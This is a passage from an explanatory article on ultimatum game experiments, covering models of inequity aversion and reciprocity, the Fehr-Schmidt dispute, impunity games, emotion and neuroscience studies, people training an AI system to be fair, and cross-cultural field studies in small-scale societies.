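Falk and Fischbacher built these judgements into a formula. A player's utility is their own money plus ρ × kindness × reciprocation. The number ρ (rho) measures how much the player cares about reciprocity. Kindness is the player's payoff minus the other's, multiplied by an intention factor. Reciprocation is how much the player raises or lowers the other's payoff compared with what the other expected. If kindness is negative, lowering the other's payoff makes reciprocation negative too, so their product is positive and adds to the player's utility.

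The intention factor is 1 if the proposer passed over a reasonable offer that would have been better for the responder. Otherwise it is ε (epsilon), a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. A responder whose ε is 0 objects to an unequal offer only if the proposer could have avoided it. For a responder whose ε is 1, the proposer's alternatives make no difference, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

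Again let the sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, below half. By accepting instead of rejecting, the responder gains s in money but also lets an unkind proposer have 1 − s. The unkindness is the gap in payoffs, 1 − 2s, multiplied by the intention factor and by p, the probability with which the responder thinks the proposer expected acceptance. The responder is indifferent between the two answers when

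s = ρ × (intention factor) × p × (1 − 2s) × (1 − s).

In equilibrium, p is also the actual probability that the responder accepts. If the equation gives a p above 1, the responder always accepts. For an offer of a fifth, p is about 0.42 divided by the product of ρ and the intention factor. A responder with a ρ of 2 accepts this offer only 21% of the time if the proposer could have split the sum equally. If the proposer had no reasonable alternative and the responder's ε is 0.2, the equation gives a p slightly above 1, so the same responder always accepts.

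The table below compares these predictions with the results. The midpoint column uses Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 | Inequity aversion | Midpoint | Falk and Fischbacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | Same rate throughout | Some rejections | Most rejections |
| 2/8 | 27% | Same rate throughout | Most rejections | Fewer |
| 8/2 | 18% | Same rate throughout | None | Same as for 2/8 |
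| 10/0 | 9% | Same rate throughout | None | Same as for 2/8 |

Falk and Fischbacher's theory does best, partly because they designed it with these results in mind. It explains why a 5/5 alternative makes the most difference and why some people reject 8/2 even when the proposer could do nothing else. But it doesn't distinguish between the last three versions, because the proposer didn't turn down a reasonable offer that was better for the responder in any of them. The observed rejection rates fall from 27% to 9%. Chance may account for some of this, but the students' ratings also become less negative, going from −48 to −9. People seem to give a proposer some credit for not choosing 10/0, and a factor that depends only on whether something better was available can't capture that.

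### Offers that nobody chose

If intentions matter, people should also mind a low offer less when no person made it. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 by having a random device set some of the offers. Responders who knew their offer was random could not blame the proposer, who would still receive the larger share. They accepted low offers much more often than responders who knew the proposer had chosen the division, but some of them still rejected very unequal offers.

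In terms of the theories above, this result supports a mixed motive, in which responders care about both the final division and intentions. They would treat both kinds of offer alike if they cared only about the division, and would never reject a random offer that gave them anything if they cared only about intentions.

Experiments with other games have produced results similar to Blount's. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) used the moonlighting game, in which the first player can either give money to the second or take money away, and the second can then pay to reward or punish the first. Second players responded strongly to moves that first players had chosen and much less to the same moves when chance had determined them, though some still punished and rewarded. In Charness's experiment with employers and workers, workers put in more effort when they received higher wages, but the relationship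 was weaker when a third party or a random device had set the wage.

Fehr and Schmidt call it surprising that two 1997 studies by Bolton, Jordi Brandts and colleagues found no evidence of people responding to intentions. On balance, the evidence suggests that people do respond to them, but the size of the effect probably depends on the game.

Some responders may dislike the inequality of a random offer but still accept it, because they don't want to take money from somebody who has done nothing wrong. The rejection rate for random offers is therefore not a pure measure of how many people dislike inequality, and the 18% who rejected 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative could be too low an estimate.

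Other experiments suggest that inequality matters less. Charness and Rabin found that people were more willing to make sacrifices to increase everybody's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than to reduce differences. A wish to increase the total can't explain rejections, but participants also stopped making sacrifices for others who wouldn't make any themselves, and sometimes punished unfair behaviour. This fits the behaviour of the responders who rejected 8/2 only when the proposer could have offered 5/5.

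A single responder may well have several of these concerns. *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game* looked at how long people took to answer in mini-ultimatum games. The response times suggest that many considered separate questions one after another, instead of weighing everything at once as a utility formula implies.

### The dispute over fitting the inequity model

Fehr and Schmidt also made a numerical claim, which led to an unusually bitter argument. They chose a mixture of α values consistent with ultimatum game results and a mixture of β values based on what proposers offered. They then used the same values to predict behaviour in two market games and two public goods games, one with punishment and one without, and concluded that the predictions fitted fairly well.

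In 2005 Avner Shaked, who had worked with Binmore on the 1985 bargaining experiment, e-mailed a pamphlet attacking this work to more than 300 game theorists. Fehr and Schmidt (2005) replied in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, dated one day after the pamphlet, and accused him of misquoting them. The dispute reached a journal when Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards.

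One objection from Binmore and Shaked was that many mixtures of α values fit the ultimatum results, so a good prediction for another game may depend partly on which mixture was chosen. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt used a different mixture in three later papers on contracts between employers and workers. The table gives both mixtures, with the smallest share that each type of responder would accept.

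| α | Smallest acceptable share | Responders of this type, 1999 | Responders of this type, contract papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything above nothing | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30% | none |
| 1 | 33% | 30% | none |
| 2 | 40% | none | 40% |
| 4 | 44% | 10% | none |

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the only possible mixture. The 1999 article described the exercise as a first test and as "rather crude". They changed the mixture because the contract games have several stages and would have been very tedious to solve for four types of people. They also used the same two types in all three contract papers, although picking new numbers for each game would have made it easier to fit.

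The simplification changes the predicted rejection rates in the ultimatum game itself. With the 1999 mixture, 70% of responders reject an offer of 20%, and 10% reject an offer of 35%. With the later mixture, 40% reject either offer.

With the 1999 mixture, a selfish proposer's best offer is a third of the sum, which 90% of responders accept, so the proposer earns 60% of the sum on average. With the later mixture, offering 40% also earns 60%, since everybody accepts. But offering next to nothing earns almost as much, because 60% of responders accept even that. In ultimatum experiments, proposers hardly ever make such low offers, and responders mostly reject them. The later mixture therefore doesn't describe the people in these experiments well, though it may have been convenient for studying contracts.

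Under the 1999 mixture, responders would reject 70% of offers of a fifth. That is well above the 44% that Falk and colleagues observed when the alternative was 5/5, and even further above the rates in the other versions. Binmore and Shaked were therefore right to doubt that one set of numbers fits everything. Fehr and Schmidt fairly replied that they had offered only a rough first test, but this means that the good fit in 1999 was weak evidence for the theory.

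Binmore and Shaked also questioned how well the model explained the contract experiments, even with the new mixture. If 60% of people are selfish and 40% equalise payoffs, choices at each stage should divide in roughly that proportion, but they often did not. Fehr and Schmidt answered that no theory of social behaviour could predict every individual's behaviour correctly, and they compared averages instead. In one experiment, the model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and the workers' average was 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 and employers paid an average of 10.4. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that many employers fitted neither type, because they paid bonuses too small to equalise payoffs or paid them only some of the time.

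The two sides also disagreed about what should replace the model. Binmore and Shaked thought that people bring various social norms into the laboratory, and that the way an experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. People keep following that norm if it is close to an equilibrium of the game, and gradually abandon it if it isn't. Fehr and Schmidt objected that this account, unlike their own model, can explain any result afterwards, because any division is an equilibrium outcome of the ultimatum game and nothing specifies in advance which norm will apply.

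Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, called the criticism "deeply flawed", while Binmore and Shaked maintained in their rejoinder that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that inequity aversion is an incomplete account and that people also respond to kind and hostile acts, but they defended the model as a simple tool that is still useful in games where a fuller theory would be too hard to solve.

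## Rejections that cost the proposer nothing

In theories of inequity aversion and reciprocity, a responder rejects an offer because doing so reduces what the proposer gets. In the impunity game, the proposer divides a sum and the responder accepts or rejects as usual, but a rejection cancels only the responder's share. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 gets nothing, and the proposer still keeps 8. In the private version, the proposer never learns that the responder rejected the offer.

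An inequity-averse responder should accept every positive offer in this game. Accepting 2 leaves the responder 6 behind the proposer, while rejecting leaves them 8 behind and 2 poorer. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting is worse by 2 + 2α, where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind, so a stronger dislike gives more reason to accept. A wish to punish can't explain a rejection either, because rejecting costs the responder 2 and takes nothing from the proposer. In the private game, the proposer would not even feel embarrassed.

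Yet in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009) found that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in the private version. They concluded that anger or moral disgust leads people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions, which may benefit them in the long run by committing them to resist unfair treatment. But about half of the rejections disappeared when the proposer had nothing to lose, so consequences also matter.

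Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, who introduced the impunity game in 1995, had seen a much larger drop. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the experiment. Ten proposers and ten responders played ten rounds, and no pair met more than once. In each round the proposer could split $4 equally or choose one unequal division, which ranged from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and $0.20. In the last five rounds, every proposer chose the unequal division and every responder accepted it, as self-interest predicts. In an ultimatum game with the same divisions, only 30% of games ended that way. The figure rose only to 46% when the experimenters could not observe who did what in the ultimatum game, so removing the power to punish made much more difference than hiding players' choices from the experimenters.

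The proposers' choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because rejecting an equal split did cost the proposer money in this design, so only the unequal division was completely safe. *Bounded Rationality in Bargaining Games*, a replication, found that responders almost never rejected equal splits but that proposers acted as if they might. This may help explain why proposers were so greedy, but not why responders accepted 20 cents out of $4.

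### Why the results differ

Yamagishi and colleagues thought the wording was responsible. Bolton and Zwick had players choose between boxes that listed payments, and their instructions did not use the words "accept" and "reject". Someone who picks the box with 20 cents over the box with nothing may not feel they are putting up with an insult.

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, suggest another reason. Bolton and Zwick's responders received unequal offers so regularly that they may have come to expect them. Yamagishi and colleagues avoided this by using the strategy method in one study and controlling which offers responders saw in the other two, but this may have made their responders doubt that the proposer was real.

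Buskens and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They had 156 students in Utrecht play 48 rounds, switching between the ultimatum game and the impunity game every 12 rounds. The proposer chose between an equal split and an 80/20 split without knowing which game it was, so unfair offers were equally common in both. Proposers learned only their total earnings, after the last round. Responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. The instructions used the words "accept" and "reject", so Bolton and Zwick's unusual wording can't fully explain their result.

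Rejection rates aren't always low when the proposers are real, however. In an online experiment reported in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games* (Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, 2025), people divided 10 cents. The average minimum acceptable offer was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 cents in a private impunity game. In the impunity game, 32% of responders demanded half, so at least that many would have rejected 2 cents.

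| Experiment | Source of the unfair offers | Decisions by each responder | Unfair offers rejected in the impunity game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Zwick | Real proposers | 10 | None in the last five rounds |
| Yamagishi and colleagues | Strategy method, or offers controlled by the experimenters | Varied between studies | 30–40% |
| Buskens and colleagues | Real proposers | 24 in each game | 6.5% |
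| Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara | Real proposers | One minimum offer | At least 32% for an offer of 2 out of 10 |

The two low rates come from experiments in which responders faced real proposers round after round, but repetition alone doesn't produce a low rate. In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2009), a brain-imaging experiment, responders rejected about 45% of unfair offers over ten rounds, though a computer program had set the offers in advance. Buskens's responders also kept switching between a game in which rejecting hurt the proposer and one in which it didn't, which must have made it obvious that rejecting in the second was futile. The online responders gave up only a few cents by rejecting. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiments vary too many at once to show which does.

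Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's result also casts doubt on anger as the only explanation. Their responders named the minimum they would accept before they saw any offer, so nobody had yet treated them badly. In a second experiment with 10 pence, the experimenters asked some players to do what they thought was morally right. This raised the average minimum in the impunity game from 3.39 to 4.23 and made no clear difference in the ultimatum game. Some people apparently reject low offers on principle, even when they are calm and rejecting achieves nothing.

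### Who finds out

The private impunity game hid a rejection from the proposer, but responders may still have worried about what the experimenter thought. In two of Yamagishi and colleagues' studies, an experimenter collected each responder's sealed envelope and later handed it back, possibly with money in it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, set out to hide the responder's decision from the experimenter too.

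Their 427 participants, all students in Hefei, China, each drew an envelope containing an offer and the money to pay it. They took the envelope into a cubicle and either pocketed the money or left it inside. They then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. For some participants, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. Some participants also read in their instructions that the proposer would learn of their decision, while others read that the proposer would not. The table shows how many rejected 2 yuan out of 10.

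| | Proposer would find out | Proposer would not find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimenter watching** | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| **Nobody watching** | 52.6% | 31.3% |

More than half of responders rejected the offer when there was one audience, and a second audience raised the rate only slightly more. Almost a third gave up the money even when nobody would know. Ma and colleagues attribute these private rejections to negative emotions, but they didn't ask participants how they felt, because asking might have undermined the anonymity. The proposers were also fictitious, although participants didn't know this.

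Another of their results makes the emotional explanation less certain. Participants also filled in an unpaid questionnaire about every possible division. In the fully private group, 36% said they would reject 2 out of 10, but 26% said they would reject 9 out of 10, which nobody could take as an insult. Some people may not want to take part in an unequal division whichever side it favours, or may not have thought hard about a hypothetical question. Private rejections therefore shouldn't all be attributed to anger.

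Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) tried the opposite combination, an ultimatum game in which a rejection cost the proposer money but the proposer did not learn the responder's answer. Responders still rejected often, which fits a wish to resist unfairness even when rejecting can't teach the proposer anything. They rejected even more often when the proposer would find out. Abbink and colleagues suspect that these responders wanted to build a reputation for toughness for responders as a group.

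### Objecting in words

If responders reject offers partly to send a message, they should reject less often when they can send one without giving up money. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, tested this with an ultimatum game over $20. In one version, responders could send the proposer a note along with their decision. Each pair played only once and the proposer had already made the offer, so the note could not earn the responder anything.

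Responders rejected 12 of 20 offers of a fifth or less (60%) when they couldn't send notes, and 6 of 19 (32%) when they could. Most responders who got these low offers and could send notes wrote something angry or disapproving, including several who took the money. One of them told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!" Proposers knew about the notes but made similar offers in both versions.

The groups are small, and Xiao and Houser's p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant. Some further support comes from experiments, cited in Chen and Kamei's *Disapproval Aversion or Inflated Inequity Acceptance?*, in which buyers who could rate sellers accepted more unfair offers.

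Xiao and Houser suggest several reasons why responders might write a note instead of rejecting an offer. Responders may feel better after expressing their anger, or they may regard the note itself as a punishment. They may also worry that accepting a low offer looks like accepting an inferior position, which a note lets them deny while still taking the money.

This last idea is the wounded-status explanation of rejections. A proposer who offers 2 out of 10 implies that the responder counts for less, and a responder who takes the money seems to agree. Takagishi and colleagues also describe unfair treatment as a possible challenge to a responder's status. This explanation fits several results that inequity aversion doesn't. Rejecting can protect a responder's standing even if it costs the proposer nothing, and this should matter more when somebody is watching, as it did in Hefei. People should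 also mind a low offer less when a random device makes it, because the offer then doesn't imply that they count for less.

To account for fully private rejections, the status explanation has to assume that people also protect their standing in their own eyes. The Utrecht experiment is harder to explain this way. A proposer who kept 80% showed the same disregard for the responder in both games, and neither game let the responder reply in words. If wounded status were the main reason for rejecting, responders should not have been five times less likely to reject when the proposer would keep the money anyway.

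### Anger and self-control

After the last round, Buskens and colleagues also asked responders to rate how angry unfair offers had made them, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was highest for the impunity game, at 1.56, although responders had rejected far fewer offers there. About 40 responders wore electrodes that recorded brain and facial muscle activity. They frowned slightly more at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. In the ultimatum game, responders whom a separate test classed as prosocial (willing to give up money for others) rejected 46% of unfair offers, and the more selfish ones rejected 27%.

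Buskens and colleagues conclude that social preferences outweigh emotions. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that anger makes people ignore consequences, but weaker evidence that anger plays no part in ordinary rejections. An angry responder usually wants to hurt the proposer, and may see no point in paying when this is impossible. Buskens and colleagues suggest that the extra anger in the impunity game could come from having no way to hit back. Responders also rated their anger only at the end, when they had to recall it.

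Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned responders in 2003 and found that those with more activity in the anterior insula rejected more unfair offers. This region is also active when people feel pain or disgust. But in the ultimatum game, the activity could accompany either an emotional reaction or the pursuit of a fair outcome. Takagishi and colleagues scanned 15 people playing the impunity game, in which rejecting an offer can't make the outcome fairer, and found the same region active when people rejected offers. But the active area barely reached the minimum size they counted as a result, and they did not correct for the number of places they searched. Even a stronger result would not show that the emotion was anger, because the insula responds to so many things.

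Experiments that alter brain activity can give better evidence about causes. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in self-control. Responders then accepted more unfair offers, while still judging them unfair. This suggests that people need self-control to resist taking the money. If rejection were an angry impulse that self-control normally holds back, the disruption should have led to more rejections. *No Change in Social Decision-Making Following Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2018) reports no effect from stimulating the right temporoparietal junction, but this is a different region, so the result doesn't contradict Knoch's.

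Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2008 that people rejected more unfair offers after a drink that temporarily lowers serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The drink did not change their mood or their judgements of fairness. Crockett's group found the effect again in 2013. Low serotonin often goes with impulsive behaviour, so this result seems to support the view that rejections are impulsive, while Knoch's supports the opposite view. But serotonin has many other effects, and the experiments can't show which of them led to the extra rejections.

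If anger drives rejections, they should become rarer once people have had time to calm down. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found in 2011 that a wait of about ten minutes made responders much more willing to accept low offers. Ronald Bosman and colleagues had found no such change after an hour. In a large online experiment in 2015, Jörg Oechssler and colleagues let responders reconsider after 24 hours. Rejections fell when the prize was lottery tickets, but not when it was cash. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2014 that drunk responders rejected unfair offers more often than sober ones. Alcohol weakens restraint, but it also makes it harder to think about anything beyond the offer, so the result doesn't show that drunk responders were angrier.

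### Rejecting to teach

Responders may also reject to change how proposers behave in future, even towards other people. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some responders that their answers in an ultimatum game would train an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make proposals. In five experiments, people changed their answers to make the system fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit.

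In the first experiment of an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Those who expected to meet the trained system later rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the groups treated higher offers alike. In the second experiment, people also rejected more when only strangers would meet the system, which suggests they were not only seeking better offers for themselves. Players received just 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

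In the first experiment, the responders who were training the system may have rejected more partly because they felt watched, and not only because they wanted to teach it. They saw a picture of a webcam on the screen as a reminder. In Hefei, an experimenter's presence alone raised the rejection rate from 31% to 58% when the proposer would not find out.

Two later results also complicate the teaching motive. In the 2024 experiments, people who had trained the system kept up their new behaviour in a later session, even though they knew their answers would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), they had people train a system that would respond to proposals, including some of their own. Accepting low offers would have earned these people the most, because it paid them during training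 and taught the system to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. They may have wanted the system to enforce fairness even at their own expense, or they may have answered as usual, without thinking about what it would learn.

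## Ultimatum games in small-scale societies

Most of the players in these experiments were university students. For a 1991 study, Roth and colleagues recruited students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo, and kept the stakes and instructions similar. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (2000), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives first-round figures for three of the cities. Proposers offered an average of 45% of the sum in Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 36% in Jerusalem. The most common offer in all three cities was half, and responders rejected between 22% and 33% of offers.

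Roth and colleagues tentatively concluded that culture made some difference. Other economists were more impressed by how similar the results were, especially after experiments in Taiwan and Java produced much the same pattern. In a research proposal, *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, Henrich and his fellow anthropologist Robert Boyd wrote that many economists had come to see this way of bargaining as innate and universal.

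Henrich had found an exception in 1996 among the Machiguenga, who live by hunting, fishing and growing manioc in the Peruvian Amazon. Each family produces almost everything it needs, and people rarely deal with strangers. Each of 21 pairs divided 20 soles, which was 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired them. The average offer was 26% and the most common was 15%. Ten offers were below 20%, yet responders rejected only one.

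Several Machiguenga told Henrich they would accept any money, whatever the proposer kept. They seemed to think being made responders was bad luck, and did not feel cheated by the proposer. The few proposers who offered half had all had more contact with Westerners, especially missionaries, than others.

To check whether his methods had produced the result, Henrich repeated the game with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. He used the same examples and test questions, and a stake of $160, also worth 2.3 days' pay. He knew both groups personally, and both played with anonymous members of a community of about 70 adults. The students offered 48% on average, and nobody rejected an offer.

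Comprehension is a harder problem. Henrich dropped several Machiguenga who could not answer practice questions after half an hour of explanation. Those who remained had answered at least two correctly, so they probably understood what a rejection would do. However, dropping the others meant that the players were no longer quite a random sample of the village.

### Fifteen societies

Twelve field researchers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies, whose members lived mainly by foraging, herding or farming. The team published its first results in 2001, and Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) gave a full account in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*. The 564 pairs each played once, without learning each other's names, to divide a sum worth at least a day's wages.

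The table shows eight of the groups. "Low offers" are those of 20% or less.

| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers rejected | Low offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
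| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | No low offers |
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The Lamalera rejections are responses to offers that the experimenter made up, because real proposers there were so generous.

In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as self-interested people would. In some groups this is weak evidence of self-interest, because even a responder who cares about fairness would accept an offer of half. The Tsimane provide better evidence, since nearly half of their offers were 30% or less and responders accepted all of these low offers. The Hadza, by contrast, rejected 43% of low offers.

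Proposers did not behave selfishly in any of the societies. Roth and colleagues found that students typically offer close to the amount that earns the proposer the most. In the small-scale societies where Henrich and colleagues could estimate that amount, the average offer was higher, though sometimes only slightly. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the larger gaps. For it to explain the offers of the Shona of Zimbabwe, they would have had to value a 50% chance of winning $9 at 4 cents. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania, and found that both groups liked gambles.

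Proposers' pessimism about responders explains offers better in some groups than in others. The average Machiguenga or Mapuche offer was at most one percentage point above the offer that would have earned proposers the most if responders were as demanding as the data allow. Among the Achuar of Ecuador the gap was 12 points, so fear of rejection could explain their offers only if it was greatly exaggerated.

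The researchers ran the game in different ways. Some explained it to a whole group, and others went from house to house. In Lamalera the players divided packets of cigarettes, so that the game would not look like gambling. Researchers working with the Aché compared the game to how the Aché share the fat of a hunted animal, and this comparison may have prompted generous offers.

Henrich and colleagues reply that differences in method did not correspond to differences in results, and that such details have little effect in experiments with students. Their best evidence comes from researchers who used the same procedure with two peoples. In the Ecuadorian village of Conambo, John Patton paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. The averages are imprecise, with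 14 or 15 proposers in each group, but neither the experimenter nor the instructions can account for the difference. Henrich and colleagues concede that differences in experimenter or instructions might explain some of the other contrasts.

### Offers above half

The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. None of the theories of fairness described earlier predicts this. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, responders accept every offer of half or more. Responders who reject offers to punish unkindness would also accept an offer of most of the sum, because such an offer is kind.

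Henrich and colleagues explain these rejections by the way people in Melanesia use gifts to gain status. Anyone who accepts a gift there, even an unwanted one, takes on a debt. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or ask for political support in return, and until then the receiver ranks below the giver. People therefore often turn down very large gifts. Nobody can collect the debt in an anonymous game, so the explanation holds only if players bring the habit or the feeling with them.

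This resembles the explanation that people reject low offers because such offers wound their status, except that here the insult is receiving too much. It may also apply outside Melanesia, for instance to the students in Hefei who said they would reject 9 yuan out of 10.

Other groups also played in ways that resembled their daily lives. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch into fixed parts for the crew, the sailmaker and others in the village, and 63% of proposers there split the sum equally. Successful Aché hunters often leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, and take no share themselves. Among the Aché, 79% of proposers offered 40% or 50% of the sum.

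The Hadza share meat too, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until nightfall to sneak meat into camp. Their low offers and frequent rejections fit this reluctance to share. The Orma called a public goods game "the harambee game" because it resembled the collections their villages hold to pay for a road or a school. They contributed 58% on average.

These parallels are persuasive, but the researchers drew most of them after seeing the results. If the Hadza had made generous offers, their habit of sharing meat would have seemed to explain those offers just as well.

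### Markets and cooperation

The team also looked for a more general explanation. Before analysing the data, the researchers ranked their societies on how much people depended on cooperation outside the family and how much they bought and sold. The researchers stood in a line, discussed their societies with the people next to them and changed places until nobody needed to move. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings for settlement size and political complexity to get an index of market integration.

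Together, the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. The fitted equation is

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration.

The Hadza scored lowest on market integration, at 1.25, and the Shona highest, at 10. In the equation, that difference corresponds to about 10 percentage points in the average offer. The difference in cooperation between the Machiguenga, who scored 1, and Lamalera, which scored 7, corresponds to almost 13 points. The equation predicts an average offer of 34% for the Machiguenga and 52% for Lamalera. The actual averages were 26% and 57%, so the equation ranks the two correctly but underestimates the gap between them.

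Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings were subjective and that they could not tell cause from effect, since people who deal fairly may find it easier to build up trade. Market integration was also correlated with settlement size, political complexity and dealings with strangers, so any of these could be responsible. A proposer's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and markets and cooperation explain about half of that.

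### A second project with standard rules

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), by Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, reports a second project, which recruited 1,762 adults from 15 populations. These included the Hadza, Tsimane and Au, who were also studied in the first project, as well as city-dwellers in Ghana and people in Missouri. Every site used the same script and test questions, and a stake of one day's wage. Unlike the first project, this one used the strategy method, with offers from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10%, so it also showed how responders would treat offers that proposers seldom made.

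In every population, responders became more likely to reject as offers fell from half to nothing, but populations differed in how many responders were willing to reject at all. Overall, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of 10%, the lowest offer that costs anything to reject. The figure was below 15% in five populations and above 60% in four others. A selfish proposer would have earned the most by offering 10% in eight of the populations and 50% in two.

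Differences between populations accounted for 34% of the variation in minimum acceptable offers. Adding each responder's age, sex, schooling, household size, income and wealth raised the figure only to 41.5%.

Low offers in the ultimatum game are also cheaper to reject, but the project's second game kept the price of punishment constant. An onlooker could pay 10% of the stake to take 30% from a player who had shared too little with someone else, so punishment cost a third of the amount taken, whatever the offer. Onlookers in every population still punished less often as offers rose towards half, so they must have been responding to unfairness and not just price.

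About two thirds of onlookers paid to punish a player who gave nothing. The share again varied greatly, from around 28% among the Tsimane and Hadza to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In the first project, the Hadza had rejected low offers more readily than most, so they seem willing to pay to resist unfair treatment of themselves but not of others.

Responders far from New Guinea also rejected offers above half. In six of the 14 non-student populations, responders became more likely to reject as offers rose from half to the whole sum, and in two of them around half or more rejected an offer of everything. Rejecting an offer of everything costs the responder a day's wage but costs the proposer nothing, since the proposer would have kept nothing anyway. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is unlikely to explain these rejections, because the players had passed a test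 of the rules and the Au behaved much as they had in the first project, which used a different procedure.

The researchers also measured generosity with dictator games, and found that populations whose onlookers punished more also gave more. Where the average onlooker's minimum acceptable offer was 10 percentage points higher, dictators gave about 2 points more, or 3 after adjusting for sample sizes and for similarities between populations on the same continent. The plausible range for the larger figure is about 1 to 5 points.

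That association concerns punishment by onlookers, not rejections in the ultimatum game. It also comes from comparing whole populations, so the people in a village who punish may not be the ones who are generous.

### Fair offers without rejections

Two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji took part in the second project, and their results show that people can be generous without punishing those who aren't. Joseph and Natalie Henrich describe the results in *Fairness Without Punishment*, a chapter in a book about the project. About 210 people live in the villages, where they fish and grow yams and manioc. Thirty-five pairs played the dictator game and then the ultimatum game, and the researchers ran the same games with students at Emory University in Atlanta.

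| | Yasawa | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift in the dictator game | 35% | 32% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 39% | 41% |
| Responders who would reject nothing | 29% | 100% |
| Responders who would reject 10% | 15% | Over 40% |
| Offer that would earn the proposer the most | 10% | 30% |

The villagers and the students made almost the same offers, but the villagers had much less financial reason to. A Yasawan proposer who offered 10% would have kept 77% of the sum on average, after allowing for rejections. Nearly half of proposers offered an equal split, and so gave up about 27% of the sum compared with offering 10%. Henrich and Henrich point out that most of the villagers had known one another all their lives, so proposers could hardly have misjudged so badly how likely their neighbours were to reject a low offer.

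Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain both how much villagers gave in the dictator game and how rarely they rejected low offers. In the dictator game 40% of villagers gave half, which in the model requires a β (dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.5. The model also assumes that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so these people should have an α (dislike of being behind) of at least 0.5 and should reject any offer below a quarter. But only 15% of responders rejected an offer of 10%.

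Responses to an offer of nothing are even more revealing, because rejecting it costs the responder nothing and makes the players equal. Anyone with an α above zero should reject it, and a purely selfish person would not care either way. Yet 71% of villagers accepted, significantly more than the half expected if they had chosen at random. Henrich and Henrich suggest that these responders cared about the total the pair received or wished the proposer well.

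The villagers did not think low offers were fair. In interviews afterwards, 17 of 19 said the proposer should offer half. All but one said they would feel angry if they received nothing, although eight of these said so only after the interviewer suggested it. Few thought the anger would make them want to punish anyone. Anger at an unfair offer may therefore be widespread even where people do not act on it.

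The results from Yasawa make the universal tendency to reject lower offers more often look less impressive. Villagers there were more likely to reject an offer of 0% than one of 10%, but their rejection rates did not differ significantly across offers from 10% to 40%. Where few people reject offers, much of the apparent response to unfairness can come from the 0% offer, which people lose nothing by rejecting.

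### Does trade teach fairness?

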